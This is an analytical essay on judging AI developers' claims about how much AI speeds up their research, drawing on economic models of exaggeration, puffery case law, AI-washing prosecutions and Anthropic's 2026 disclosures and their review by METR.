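Lying usually carries some penalty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models this as a penalty that grows with the distance between the claim and the truth. The penalty can represent the risk of an audit, the effort of falsifying accounts or a dislike of lying. The sender still wants readers to overestimate the truth, but loses k times the square of its exaggeration, where k measures how severe the penalty is.

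Kartik solves the version with evenly spread values, so we can see what happens when a developer wants readers to believe a figure 0.5 above the true one, the point at which cheap talk fails completely. If k is 1, overstating the figure by some amount hurts the developer as much as if readers' belief missed its preferred value by the same amount.

| True speedup | What the developer claims | What readers conclude |
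|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.25 | 1.60 | 1.25 |
| 1.5 | 1.92 | 1.5 |
| 2.0 | 2.47 | 2.0 |
| Above 2.32 | 3.0 | About 2.66 |

Nearly every developer exaggerates, but readers can still work out the exact speedup if it is below 2.32. Each developer has to claim more than slower ones do, but no claim can exceed 3, so those with speedups above 2.32 all make the same claim. Readers' typical error is only 0.11, compared with 0.58 when exaggeration carries no penalty.

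These developers gain nothing by exaggerating, but any one that stopped would be underestimated. If the developer at 1.5 claimed exactly 1.5, readers would assume the usual inflation and conclude that it was at 1.18. Kartik gives the example of stock analysts whose employers also do business with the companies they review. These analysts tend to inflate their recommendations, but the more their pay depends on accuracy, the less they should inflate them.

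As the penalty for lying shrinks, more developers make the top claim, and if it is very small they all do. Claims approach the truth as the penalty grows. Milgrom's salesman, who cannot falsify anything, is the extreme case in which the penalty is prohibitive. In Kartik's example, claims convey some information as long as b is below k + 1/4, so the penalty raises the limit of 1/4 by k.

AI developers probably risk more by giving a false number in a share prospectus than in a podcast interview, so readers should discount the interview more heavily. A false count of code is also riskier than a false estimate of what staff would have achieved without AI, because someone could check the count. But readers can't calculate the exact discount without the ratio of k to b, which nobody can look up. A reader who took the claim of 2.47 at face value would overestimate the true figure by almost half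 a point, and one who applied the same discount to an honest developer's claim would underestimate it.

Credulous readers can also discourage lying. A developer that expects some people to believe every word must avoid convincing them of more than it wants. Kartik shows that if a share q of readers is credulous, this works like a lying cost with k equal to q/(1−q), except that the cost is lowest when the claim matches the belief the developer wants people to hold, rather than the truth. If the developer wants belief to be as high as possible, credulous readers give it no reason for restraint.

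The example caps speedups at 3, but real speedups have no obvious upper limit. Kartik and other economists found that without a ceiling, senders with different true values can all make different claims, even if they lose only a little by lying. Inflation in the example would then level off at about 0.5, and readers could subtract it. So even if developers quote ever larger multiples, the multiples can still be informative if readers know how much to subtract.

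Kartik also lets the sender make vague claims. A developer whose true figure is 1.6 can claim "between 1.5 and 3" without lying, and so without penalty, but sceptical readers treat this as a claim of 1.5. Vagueness therefore has no advantage over an exact claim, though it would if readers assumed the middle of the range.

### A checked figure beside an unchecked one

Companies usually publish hard (verifiable) and soft (unverifiable) information together. In *A Theory of Hard and Soft Information* (2015), Bertomeu and Marinovic analyse a company that can use both. In their model, some soft statements are as informative as hard ones, but a company that makes only soft statements tends to convey bad news, much as silence does in the unraveling argument.

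Bertomeu and Marinovic also find that soft statements are more credible when they are unfavourable. Anthropic's warning that its own code count overstated the gain in productivity was therefore more credible than a boast would have been. But in their model, misreporting is more likely when a company issues soft information together with hard information. This may be because readers already distrust a soft claim made on its own, so a company has less to gain from a false one. If a developer published an audited code count alongside its staff's estimate of their own speedup, the audit would not verify the estimate.

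A verifiable figure helps readers assess an unverifiable one when arithmetic links the two. For example, a verified pace of improvement would narrow the range of research labour that a developer could plausibly claim.

Narrowing the range can also make the soft claim uninformative. Bertomeu and Marinovic conclude that requiring disclosure of hard information reduces how much soft information is communicated. Crawford and Sobel's model shows one way this could happen. If an outside assessor establishes that the speedup is between 2.0 and 2.4, the developer that wants to exaggerate by 0.1 now wants to exaggerate by a quarter of the remaining range. At that ratio, readers learn nothing more from its claim. They are still better off, because their typical error is about 0.12, half of what it was with only the developer's three words. Losing the soft information would matter more if it concerned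 something the assessor had not measured.

Merging verifiable and unverifiable information is worse than printing them side by side because, according to Bertomeu and Marinovic, merging makes all of it unverifiable. A developer might have a verifiable count showing 40 times as much code, judge that a quarter of the extra code is useful, and publish only the combined figure, a tenfold gain in "useful output". An outsider can't check that figure or recover the count from it. A developer that wants to be believed should publish the count and the judgment separately.

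### What people do in the laboratory

The theory assumes that senders exploit every opportunity to mislead and that receivers expect them to. Economists have tested this with experiments in which a sender sees a number and advises a receiver, who has to guess it. The receiver earns more by matching the number, but the sender earns more if the guess is somewhat too high. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* summarizes about 25 years of such experiments. Senders convey less as their interests diverge from the receivers', as Crawford and Sobel predicted, but there is little or no sign of the ranges the theory predicts. Senders tend to add something to the true number, so receivers can work out more than the theory says they should.

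In experiments by Cai and Wang (2006), senders' messages were more informative than the most informative equilibrium allows, and receivers relied on them more than that equilibrium predicts. Cai and Wang call this overcommunication. Average payoffs for both senders and receivers were still very close to the predicted ones.

This research can test senders against the maximum number of statements that theory allows in equilibrium. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), which applies the model to the honesty of language models, points out that a sender who uses fewer statements than the maximum may be in a less informative equilibrium, but one who uses many more reveals more than any such equilibrium allows. With a bias of 0.05, the maximum is three, so a sender who reliably distinguished five levels of speedup would be well over it.

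Lafky, Lai and Lim describe two reasons people may overcommunicate: they dislike lying, or they don't think many steps ahead. In models of limited strategic thinking, the simplest sender tells the truth. A slightly more sophisticated sender assumes that readers believe everything, and so adds 0.1 to the figure. Readers who anticipate this subtract 0.1, and a sender who anticipates them adds 0.2. If people stop after a step or two, their claims remain partly honest. The distinction matters for AI developers because a dislike of lying could persist when the stakes are high, but lawyers and communications staff reviewing a claim would probably correct a failure to think ahead.

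Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, again found overcommunication, this time with participants in Taiwan. The participants played a game with five possible true states and a simpler one with three, and their behaviour in the simpler game was closer to what the theory predicts. This suggests that some of the excess honesty comes from the difficulty of the game, and that experienced senders would show less of it.

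Fréchette (2017) confirms that verifiability matters to ordinary people, since senders were more informative and receivers more receptive when messages could be checked. People conveyed too much when information was verifiable and too little when it was not, which at first seems to contradict the other results. But these experiments also varied how far senders could commit in advance to a rule for what they would say. In theory, commitment lets even unverifiable messages be informative, so the shortfall probably comes from senders who failed to make full use of it.

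Unlike these participants, a company may have a share price to protect, and many people draft and review its official statements. Those statements are therefore likely to fit the theory better than a student's advice in a laboratory does. An engineer telling a colleague how much AI helps is more like the student, with a weaker motive to exaggerate and less time to plan it. Informal remarks by staff may therefore be more informative than the company's headline figure, provided that the staff know how much AI helps.

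## What is puffery, and why is vagueness rewarded?

Puffery is praise or optimism too vague for anyone to prove false. American courts let sellers use it freely, on the theory that no reasonable person relies on it. In 1957 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices US advertising, defined it as exaggeration about a product's quality that buyers should expect and whose truth nobody can precisely determine (quoted in *Persuasive Puffery*, Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2014). It takes at least two forms, according to Kilpatrick Townsend's *Advertising Basics*: the blustering boast and the vague claim to be better than comparable products. A developer that says AI is "transforming" its research is probably engaging in puffery.

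### Where courts draw the line

In *Southland Sod Farms v. Stover Seed Co*, rival growers sued the sellers of Bonsai, a slow-growing lawn grass advertised with the slogan "Less is More" and the claim "50% Less Mowing". On appeal, Judge Brunetti (1997) held that the slogan was puffery but the percentage was not, because it was specific, measurable and based on product tests. Brunetti cited an earlier case in which the court refused to call the claim "seven times more breathable" puffery, since such a number gives the impression that somebody tested it. A claim that engineers are seven times as productive would presumably give the same impression.

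The ruling only allowed the rivals to try to prove the 50% claim false at trial. They could challenge the tests behind it, which a slogan like "Less is More" does not have. The rivals objected that the tests covered only the first spring after an autumn planting, when young Bonsai starts growing about a month later than similar grasses. The researcher behind one test first testified that he had used grass planted in 1987, then changed the date to 1989 because he had not received one of the varieties until that year. He also admitted that in 1992, after the rivals subpoenaed his records, he had prepared data sheets dated 1989.

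Shareholder suits are less predictable. Investors in the software company GitLab alleged that it had overhyped its AI and misled them about customer demand. Keystone reports that a California court dismissed the complaint in August 2025, finding that the statements were either forward-looking or puffery and that the investors had not shown falsity or intent. One statement was "we already have 14 AI features available to our customers". The number of features can be checked, but it doesn't show whether customers wanted them. Law360's *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (2026) credits the phrase "we believe" with helping to protect GitLab.

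### Does a reasonable listener ignore it?

The case for ignoring puffery is that sellers would boast whether or not the boast was true, so it carries no information. The reasonable person in law is much like the sceptical reader in the theory of cheap talk.

In *On Puffery*, Tushnet (2019) objects that judges have no evidence that real consumers behave this way. Courts neither require nor allow evidence of how people react to puffery. In the grass case, for example, the judges admitted a consumer survey about the company's charts but dealt with "Less is More" in two sentences, citing no evidence of how buyers understood it. Tushnet would therefore base the doctrine on whether a claim is too hard for a court to evaluate.

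Sellers evidently think puffery works. Chakraborty and Harbaugh cite a study that found it in 58% of 1,000 television advertisements. A University of Missouri study of Airbnb listings found that puffery adds commercial value, according to the African Marketing Confederation's *Are vague claims good for your brand* (2026). In an experiment by Kamins and Marks, which Chakraborty and Harbaugh also cite, people believed puffery about one feature of a product when the seller conceded that another was weak. Readers have reason to be careful when a developer admits that one of its figures is inflated, because the admission may make the developer's next claim more persuasive than it should be.

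Investors have more reason to be careful than holidaymakers, so this evidence may not apply to them. But Bao, Dukes and Xiao find in *Puffery as Occlusion* that even puffery with no information in it can affect a purchase if the buyer has limited attention and already leans towards the product. Some investors in AI companies are probably like this.

### Why a number is riskier than a mood

If courts punish false numbers but not vague optimism, companies have a reason to be vague, and lawyers advise them accordingly. Mondaq's *Recent NAD Decision Largely Rejects Puffery Defenses* gives advertisers three rules for staying within puffery: use hyperbole, do not mention competitors and do not highlight specific elements of the product. Law360's *Operational AI Washing*, which advises companies accused of exaggerating their AI, describes the puffery defence as particularly well suited to statements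 about what AI can do, but warns that it fails when a company has combined its aspirations with hard metrics. Technical language can also be risky. In one case it describes, legal claims over statements with specialised AI terms survived a motion to dismiss because the judge could not evaluate the terms at that stage, while claims over the plain-English versions were dismissed.

In Kartik's model of lying, a larger penalty for exaggeration makes claims more informative. The law penalizes exaggeration in specific claims but hardly at all in vague ones, which is a good reason to give numerical claims more weight than vague descriptions.

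The same penalty can make an honest company vague. Suppose a developer's best estimate of its uplift is 2.5, but its evidence is consistent with anything from 1.5 to 4. If it publishes 2.5 and an auditor later finds 1.8, it will look dishonest. If it says only that AI has "dramatically" raised output, it avoids that risk whatever the auditor finds. Readers therefore can't infer from a vague statement that the developer's figure is poor, as they could if developers could easily prove their figures.

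Oral statements can carry the risk too. Weinstein, Richter and Epstein's *Chancery Holds Specific Oral Statements About Post-Closing Plans May Exceed Mere Puffery* describes a March 2026 Delaware case in which a magistrate refused to dismiss fraud claims based on a company's oral statements.

### How a vague boast can persuade

Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that a boast can raise sales even though sensible buyers do not take it literally. In their example, a product has two qualities, one scoring 3 and the other 1, and buyers don't know which is which. Half of the buyers care three times as much about the first quality as about the second, and the other half care three times as much about the second as about the first. The price is 10.

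If the seller says nothing, every buyer expects a score of 2 for each quality and values the product at 8 (3 × 2 + 1 × 2). Tastes vary at random, so about 12% buy it anyway. If the seller praises the stronger quality, the buyers who care most about it value the product at 10 (3 × 3 + 1 × 1), and half of them buy. The other buyers now value it at 6, and about 2% of them buy. Overall, the share of buyers who buy rises to about 26%. Praising the weaker quality would sell just as much, so the seller has no reason to lie.

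The boast works because few people would buy without it, so the seller has more customers to win than to lose. If the price were 6, the boast would reduce the share of people who buy from about 88% to 74%. The boast also works only if the seller doesn't know what each buyer prefers. Otherwise the seller would praise whatever each buyer preferred, and buyers would ignore the praise.

This gives a seller with a poor product another reason to be vague. If it disclosed verifiable facts, buyers might learn that both qualities were bad, but if it boasts about one, they infer only that this is the better of the two. Similarly, a developer could attract engineers by praising its coding tools, even if AI had barely changed its overall pace of research.

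### An experiment with vague disclosure

Puffery gives a listener nothing to check, but some vague statements are true and provable. A sceptical reader treats "between 1.5 and 3" as 1.5, as Grossman's buyer took "at least six" apples to mean six. But an experiment in Munich found that many people assume the middle of the range instead.

In *Spin Doctors*, Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021) had 158 people play a disclosure game for 15 rounds. In each round, a sender saw a whole number from 0 to 5, all equally likely, and a receiver had to guess it. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when receivers guessed high. Senders could not lie. In one version, they could stay silent or give any range that contained the number. In the other, they could only give the exact number or stay silent.

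A sender with a 2 does best to say "between 2 and 5", because a receiver who assumes the middle guesses 3.5, while a sceptical one still guesses 2. The most common messages followed this pattern almost exactly, except that senders with a 1 more often stayed silent. Receivers' guesses clustered at the bottom of the range and at its exact middle. Deversi and colleagues classified 57% of receivers as sophisticated and the rest as naive.

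Requiring exact numbers replaced some of the vagueness with silence. Senders disclosed something 75% of the time when they could use ranges and 51.5% of the time when they could not. With exact numbers, senders with a 0 or a 1 almost never disclosed, those with a 2 did so 40% of the time, and those with a 3 or more over 80% of the time. Naive receivers also misread silence, since they tended to assume that a silent sender was average.

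Precision probably helped receivers, though the evidence is not overwhelming. When senders followed the strategy that theory recommends, the average guess was 3.40 with ranges and 2.87 with exact numbers. Across all senders, the averages were 2.85 and 2.66, a difference that could easily be chance. Precision significantly improved the accuracy of naive receivers. Across all receivers, the improvement became statistically significant when the experimenters left out the 30% of interactions in which senders had departed from the recommended strategy. Leaving out only the 12 interactions in which a sender hid a 5 made it significant at the looser 10% level. The experimenters argue that companies are more like the senders who followed the strategy, because companies have more experience and more at stake, which seems reasonable.

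A developer could use the same tactic by saying that AI makes its staff "two to ten times as productive, depending on the task". That might be true even if the figure were close to two for nearly every task, but a naive reader would assume it was about six on average.

### AI claims that were specific and false

"AI washing" means overstating what a company's AI can do or how much the company uses it. The table shows five American cases, four of them from Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test*. The fifth is *Kevin Kulak v. Itshak (“Itzik”) On, et al*, a private suit that Chancellor McCormick (2026) decided in Delaware.

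| Company | What it claimed | What the authorities alleged or found | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, investment adviser (2024) | Its AI could predict which companies and trends were "about to make it big" | It lacked the AI capabilities it advertised | $225,000 penalty, with no admission or denial |
| Global Predictions, investment adviser (2024) | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | It lacked the AI capabilities it advertised | $175,000 penalty, with no admission or denial |
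| Kubient, advertising technology (2024) | Its software prevented about 300% more advertising fraud than rival products | It had analysed no actual data | The former chief executive pleaded guilty in a related accounting-fraud case and received a year and a day in prison |
| Nate, shopping app (2025) | Its AI completed purchases without human help, with a success rate of 93% to 97% | The automation rate was "effectively zero", and contractors placed the orders by hand | The founder faces fraud charges and has pleaded not guilty |
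| Movado PT Technologies, exercise app (2026) | It had a "fully autonomous exercise coach" | It had no working product | The founders are liable for fraudulently inducing a $250,000 investment |

The Movado claim contained no number, but it was specific enough to be false, because the company either had such a coach or did not. The founders argued that their statements were forward-looking. McCormick rejected that argument because the investor presentation used the present tense and did not call the technology a work in progress. One founder had admitted under oath that the platform was only a "vision".

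The limits of liability remain unclear because the earlier AI cases mostly ended in settlements. Nate's founder, who raised more than $40 million, may be the first to test those limits at trial. Quinn Emanuel counts 16 private class actions over AI in 2025, up from seven in 2023, though such suits often fail. The Daily Journal reports that a court dismissed one about Tesla's self-driving claims after finding that many of the statements were forward-looking, accompanied by adequate warnings, or puffery.

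All these cases concerned products or services, not the pace of a company's internal research. Prosecutors can compare Nate's claimed success rate with who placed the orders. A false claim of faster research would be much harder to disprove because it allows no such comparison.

### Five questions for a speedup claim

To tell puffery from a factual claim, courts and the Federal Trade Commission often ask whether a statement is general or specific, whether anyone could measure it, and whether it is phrased as fact or opinion, according to vLex's *Types of Claims*. A claim about research acceleration needs a stricter test, because "faster" can refer to so many things. A reader can ask whether the sentence names:

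- a quantity, such as time per task or volume of code
- a baseline, such as the same work without AI or the company's own pace in 2024
- a period over which someone measured it
- a population, meaning whose work or which tasks it covers
- a method by which the company got the figure.

"50% Less Mowing" had a quantity and cited tests, but it did not mention that the tests covered only young grass in spring. The rivals' objection was therefore about the period and the population. Here are three invented sentences about AI research, from the vaguest to the most precise:

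A. "AI is transforming the way we do research."

B. "AI has made our engineers three times as productive."

C. "From March to May 2026, our 200 training engineers took 40% less time per task, on average, when a random draw let them use AI than when it did not, according to our task logs."

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | None | Unclear: tasks, code or useful results? | Average time per task |
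| Baseline | None | Unclear: without AI now, or before AI? | Tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI |
| Period | None | None | March to May 2026 |
| Population | "We" | "Our engineers", perhaps all of them | 200 training engineers |
| Method | None | None | Random draw and task logs |

No evidence could show that A is false. A court might not treat B as puffery, judging by the "seven times more breathable" case, but an outsider would not know what to measure to check it. Adding "we believe" might reduce the legal risk without making the claim any clearer.

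An outsider with access to the draw and the logs could check C. It is also the least impressive of the three claims, since taking 40% less time means working about 1.7 times as fast, and the result covers only one group's tasks.

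## What have AI developers said about their own speedup?

Some of the developers' claims are impossible to test, but an auditor could reproduce others from the company's records. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in July 2025 that Meta had begun to see glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves. He gave no quantity, baseline or method, so the statement is close to puffery. Google has given figures. In a podcast interview in June 2025, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that about 30% of its code used AI suggestions, but put the gain in engineering speed at only 10%. A month earlier, Google had announced that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that designs algorithms, had cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. The tools have improved greatly since then, but Pichai's figures show that the share of code that uses AI suggestions can be much larger than the gain in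 speed.

OpenAI has published data on the work its researchers give to coding agents, and it set a goal of building an AI research "intern" by September 2026. Neither is a measure of its research speed. Anthropic's claims are easier to test for consistency because the company has given figures for the same few quantities several times in 2026, in safety documents, an essay and a share prospectus.

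### Counting code

In its June 2026 essay, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase in May. Before Claude Code came out in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The count covers lines that reached production and that Anthropic could trace to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative, because the tracing has gaps and the lines not traced to Claude include automatically generated files. Its leaders had publicly given a higher figure, 90% or more, which also covered scripts and experimental code.

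The prospectus gives a third figure. According to *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a brief on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September. LeMagIT's headline, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), applies the figure to Claude's code, but it refers to Anthropic's whole codebase. The figure could mean that the 80% rose by ten points in four months. Since the prospectus does not define a contribution, it could also be the broader count that Anthropic's leaders were already using in the spring.

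The volume of code has the same problem. In the body of the essay, Anthropic found that the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In the opening, it gives the same multiple relative to 2021–2025. The two figures can't both be exactly right, because output per engineer was flat until 2024 and rose in 2025. But the discrepancy is probably small. If output in 2025 averaged 1.5 times the old level, the five-year average would be only 10% higher than the 2024 level.

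The step from 8 to more than 45 is much harder to explain. Anthropic's chart shows a multiple of about 2.5 in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 in the second. Output grew by a factor of 2.3, then 1.4, and then, if the prospectus continues the same series, 5.6 in a single quarter. The 8 and the 45 are both per engineer per day with 2024 as the baseline, but the essay counts lines merged and the prospectus counts code contributed. If contributions include code that never reaches production, part of the jump comes from the difference in definitions. Better models and larger teams of agents could also have caused it.

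Claude's share of the code provides a rough check on whether the definition changed. In May, at most 20% of lines came from sources other than Claude. Total output per engineer was 8 times the 2024 volume, so that remainder was at most 1.6 times what an engineer produced in 2024. If the remainder stayed at 1.6 times while the total rose to 45 times the 2024 volume, Claude's share would have been over 96%. "Over 90%" allows for that, but a company with 96% would probably have said "over 95%". If the share was close to 90%, the remainder had grown to about 4.5 times an engineer's 2024 output, even though many engineers had nearly stopped typing code. Automatically generated files or a broader count could explain that growth. The arithmetic makes a change of definition somewhat more likely, but it can't establish one.

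Code output is also surging outside AI research. Anthropic points out that GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software, recorded about a billion commits (saved changes) in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026. That is about fourteen times the 2025 rate, but few people would claim that software in general is improving fourteen times as fast. Anthropic conceded that its own eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. As evidence that the code is good, it reports that 76% of Claude's coding sessions on the most open-ended tasks succeeded in May, up 50 percentage points in six months, though Claude also judged whether they succeeded.

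### What would eight times the code be worth?

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated how much more a researcher achieves overall if they produce 8 times as much code. (This was Kwa's own view, and some colleagues disagreed.) If coding took half of the researcher's time before AI, and AI helps with nothing else, the Cobb-Douglas formula gives an overall uplift of 8 to the power of one half, or about 2.8 times.

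One objection is that the other half of the job limits the gain. Someone still has to choose the experiments, wait for them to run and make sense of the results, and more code does not speed up any of that. Kwa answers that if this other work were such a tight bottleneck, researchers would not be producing 8 times as much code. If every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work to be useful, cutting coding time to zero would only free half of the day for that other work. Researchers could then do twice as much of it, and would have a use for only twice as much code.

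Less extreme cases need a formula that lets code substitute for other work more or less easily. Economists measure how easily with the elasticity of substitution, which is 0 in the case just described and 1 under Cobb-Douglas. For each elasticity, one can calculate the coding speed that would lead a sensible researcher to produce 8 times as much code.

| Elasticity | How much faster coding must be | Share of time spent coding | Uplift |
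|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 |

The uplift hardly depends on how well code substitutes for other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers spend less time on it, so they must code extremely fast to reach 8 times the volume, and they spend the time they save on other work. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of the day on it and don't have to code nearly as fast.

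All of this assumes that researchers divide their time well and that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Both assumptions are doubtful. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Taking a middle value of 1.8 reduces the eightfold increase in code to 4.4-fold and the uplift to 2.1. One reader of Kwa's draft suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that half of the new code might be nearly worthless. That would mean 2.7 times as much useful code and an uplift of about 1.6. People may also write more code because agents have made it enjoyable, or because a high line count gets noticed. Anthropic says it does not reward staff for lines of code.

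The bottleneck argument therefore still holds in a weaker form. An engineer who read Kwa's analysis said that agents let the team test product ideas faster, but that the team found good ideas about as often as before. At Anthropic, human review of code became a bottleneck, and staff came up with far more ideas than the company could pursue. Kwa allowed for such problems and estimated an uplift of about 2.5, with less than 2 possible but unlikely. That seems a fair interpretation of the 8, though only Anthropic's own data could test its weakest assumption, that people do not waste their new capacity.

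An uplift of 2.8 could also mean a much smaller speedup in overall progress. Cotra's method, with equal weights, converts it to a speedup of about 1.3. Kwa, who gives labour a weight of 0.55 and applies it in one step, gets nearly 1.8 from the same uplift. If the 45 were directly comparable with the earlier 8, the uplift would be 6.7 and Cotra's method would give 1.8. Switching from Cotra's formula to Kwa's therefore changes the result about as much as replacing 8 with 45.

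### Who gets the credit for a jump?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that scored 5.8 points above the company's AECI trend. The trend had been rising by 13.6 points a year, so the model was about five months ahead of it. Anthropic calculated that the trend had become either 1.9 or 4.3 times as steep, depending on which earlier model it took as the start of the new slope.

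Anthropic credited this jump to its human researchers, which matters because the threshold depends on the cause of a speedup as well as its size. The figures alone might have suggested that Anthropic was near or past a doubling. In the model's system card, where developers publish test results and safety findings, Anthropic put the acceleration due to AI "well short of" a sustained doubling. It also admitted that its best evidence for crediting people was the hardest to substantiate publicly.

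That is an unusually candid description of soft information, or at least of hard information that was too commercially sensitive to reveal. To show who had made the advances, Anthropic would have had to say what they were, and rivals could have copied them. Disclosure theory implies that readers shouldn't hold such a silence against a company, but it gives them no reason to believe the claim, which mattered a great deal here.

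Two later facts are in Anthropic's favour. The first is that Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend, so the jump with Mythos Preview had not yet become a faster trend. Nine days was too short for Mythos Preview's release to have affected Opus 4.7, although staff had used Mythos Preview internally before then. The second fact, which is better evidence, is that METR saw internal data in the autumn and judged that factors other than AI had probably played a large role in the faster progress of late 2025, according to Brinsa. Some of the work on Mythos Preview presumably dates from that period.

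Another part of Anthropic's reasoning looks weaker in hindsight. In April it estimated that AI would have to make its staff about 40 times as productive to double the pace of progress. Staff had reported a factor of 4 in the March poll, and Cotra calculated that a factor of only 4 to 9 would be enough at the outset. If Cotra is closer to right, the staff's estimate would have put Anthropic close to the threshold in the spring. Anthropic did say that the true uplift was probably somewhat lower than 4, but the way it converted productivity into progress did far more to make the threshold look distant.

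### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 and found that its evidence on automated research did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it completely. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of the model.

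The next Risk Report, published in August, covered the models Anthropic had by 15 July. Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that they included "Model 2", which was stronger than anything the company had released and which it did not plan to release. In the public text, quoted by Brinsa, Anthropic described a substantial speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

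METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from other figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

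METR has a good point. Nobody can measure research acceleration to within 2%, so the evidence cannot settle whether the figure is 1.97 or 2.03. The public statement, "not yet", implied more precision than the private estimate had. It matched Anthropic's best guess, so it did not misstate what the company believed, but it left out the company's doubt about whether it had crossed its own threshold.

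Anthropic might reply that the exact crossing point matters little for safety. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the company's explanation that a doubling is a potential early warning, not the danger itself. It most fears self-reinforcing progress that, within a year, amounts to multiplying computing power by between a thousand and ten billion. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But a warning is only useful if the company gives it while the evidence is still uncertain.

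The wording continued to move through the autumn:

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview system card | Well short of a doubling due to AI |
| August | Risk Report, public version | "Not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Risk Report, private version | Just below 2, but plausibly above it |
| September | Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 |
| Early November | First amendment to the prospectus | "May imminently meet" the threshold |
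| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | This model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | Threshold met, on expectation |

The September figure, which comes from Mowshowitz, is consistent with the August one. Anthropic gave an upper bound in August and a lower bound in September, and 1.97 fits both. But a reader who saw only the August figure would have formed a different impression from one who saw only the September figure.

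The November statements are also compatible. As Zinner points out, the system card is about a single model, while the second amendment is about where Anthropic expects its research to go. But the two amendments came only about a week apart. The pace of research can't have changed much in that time, so either Anthropic's judgment changed or its willingness to state it did. METR published its assessment between the two amendments, on 5 November. Anthropic had the right to redact that assessment, so it must have known the conclusions before anyone else did.

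### Hype, caution or doubt?

The argument that the claims are hype rests mainly on Anthropic's prospectus. The company was selling shares in a business that, on Mowshowitz's reading, depends on faster research. One would expect a company that wanted to look fast to report an undefined multiple that rises from 8 to 45 in a quarter, and to announce, based on models that do not yet exist, that it has met a threshold called "dramatic acceleration".

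A company intent on hype would be unlikely to have written the August report. "About twice as fast" would have been more impressive than "not yet by a factor of 2", and METR thinks it would have been more accurate too. Anthropic also lowered its own figures for code and staff productivity. Meeting the threshold brings obligations, which makes the November announcement more burdensome than ordinary boasting, though investors may still have liked it.

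Anthropic may instead have kept its figures low, out of caution or to avoid those obligations. It had a motive, because it planned to complete several demanding safety measures by the time its models reached the threshold, and Mowshowitz judged in August that it was not close to finishing them all. The measures included ambitious security projects and comprehensive logging of its AI development, with AI analysing the logs. The errors and judgment calls also fit this explanation: the missing survey answer counted as a negative, the 40-fold conversion, and a public text firmer than the private one.

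However, Anthropic chose to give METR the private report, unreleased benchmark scores and interviews with staff. If Anthropic had been intent on hiding the 1.97, it would not have handed over the figures that produced that number. Mowshowitz had expected that if a model crossed a threshold without causing harm, Anthropic would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. Instead, the company announced in November that it had met a threshold, although it might have delayed longer by pointing to the models it already had.

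There is plenty of evidence that people inside Anthropic did not know how much AI was speeding up their work. The company's measures gave conflicting results for Model 2. On AECI, the model was only about 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, roughly a month's progress. But on CoBench, which tests whether a model can find the root causes of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. (Anthropic thinks 85% would indicate a model able to replace its research staff.) Some of the clearest tests were no longer useful because models had reached the top of the scale, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR found that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to combine the evidence. Brinsa adds that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speedup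 came from AI.

Real uncertainty best explains the spread of the figures, but it does not explain why Anthropic gave a doubtful 1.97 in private and a plain "not yet" in public. August is the only point in this record where outsiders can compare Anthropic's public statement with what it had written privately about the same models at the same time. The public statement was more reassuring, so understatement explains that episode better than hype does. Hype is a more plausible explanation for the code figures, but no private text is available to compare them with.

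Brinsa reports that after METR's assessment, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". McCandlish also repeated the company's reason for the redactions. That reason is a reasonable defence for redacting training metrics and research methods, but not for redacting the sentence in which Anthropic called it plausible that the speedup already exceeded 2, because a rival could not have built anything with that sentence.

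## Can staff judge how much faster AI makes them?

Much of what Anthropic has published about its speedup comes from asking its staff. Staff have less reason than a press office to exaggerate, but that helps only if they can tell how much AI speeds them up. A trial in early 2025 cast doubt on whether programmers can. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 experienced programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one.

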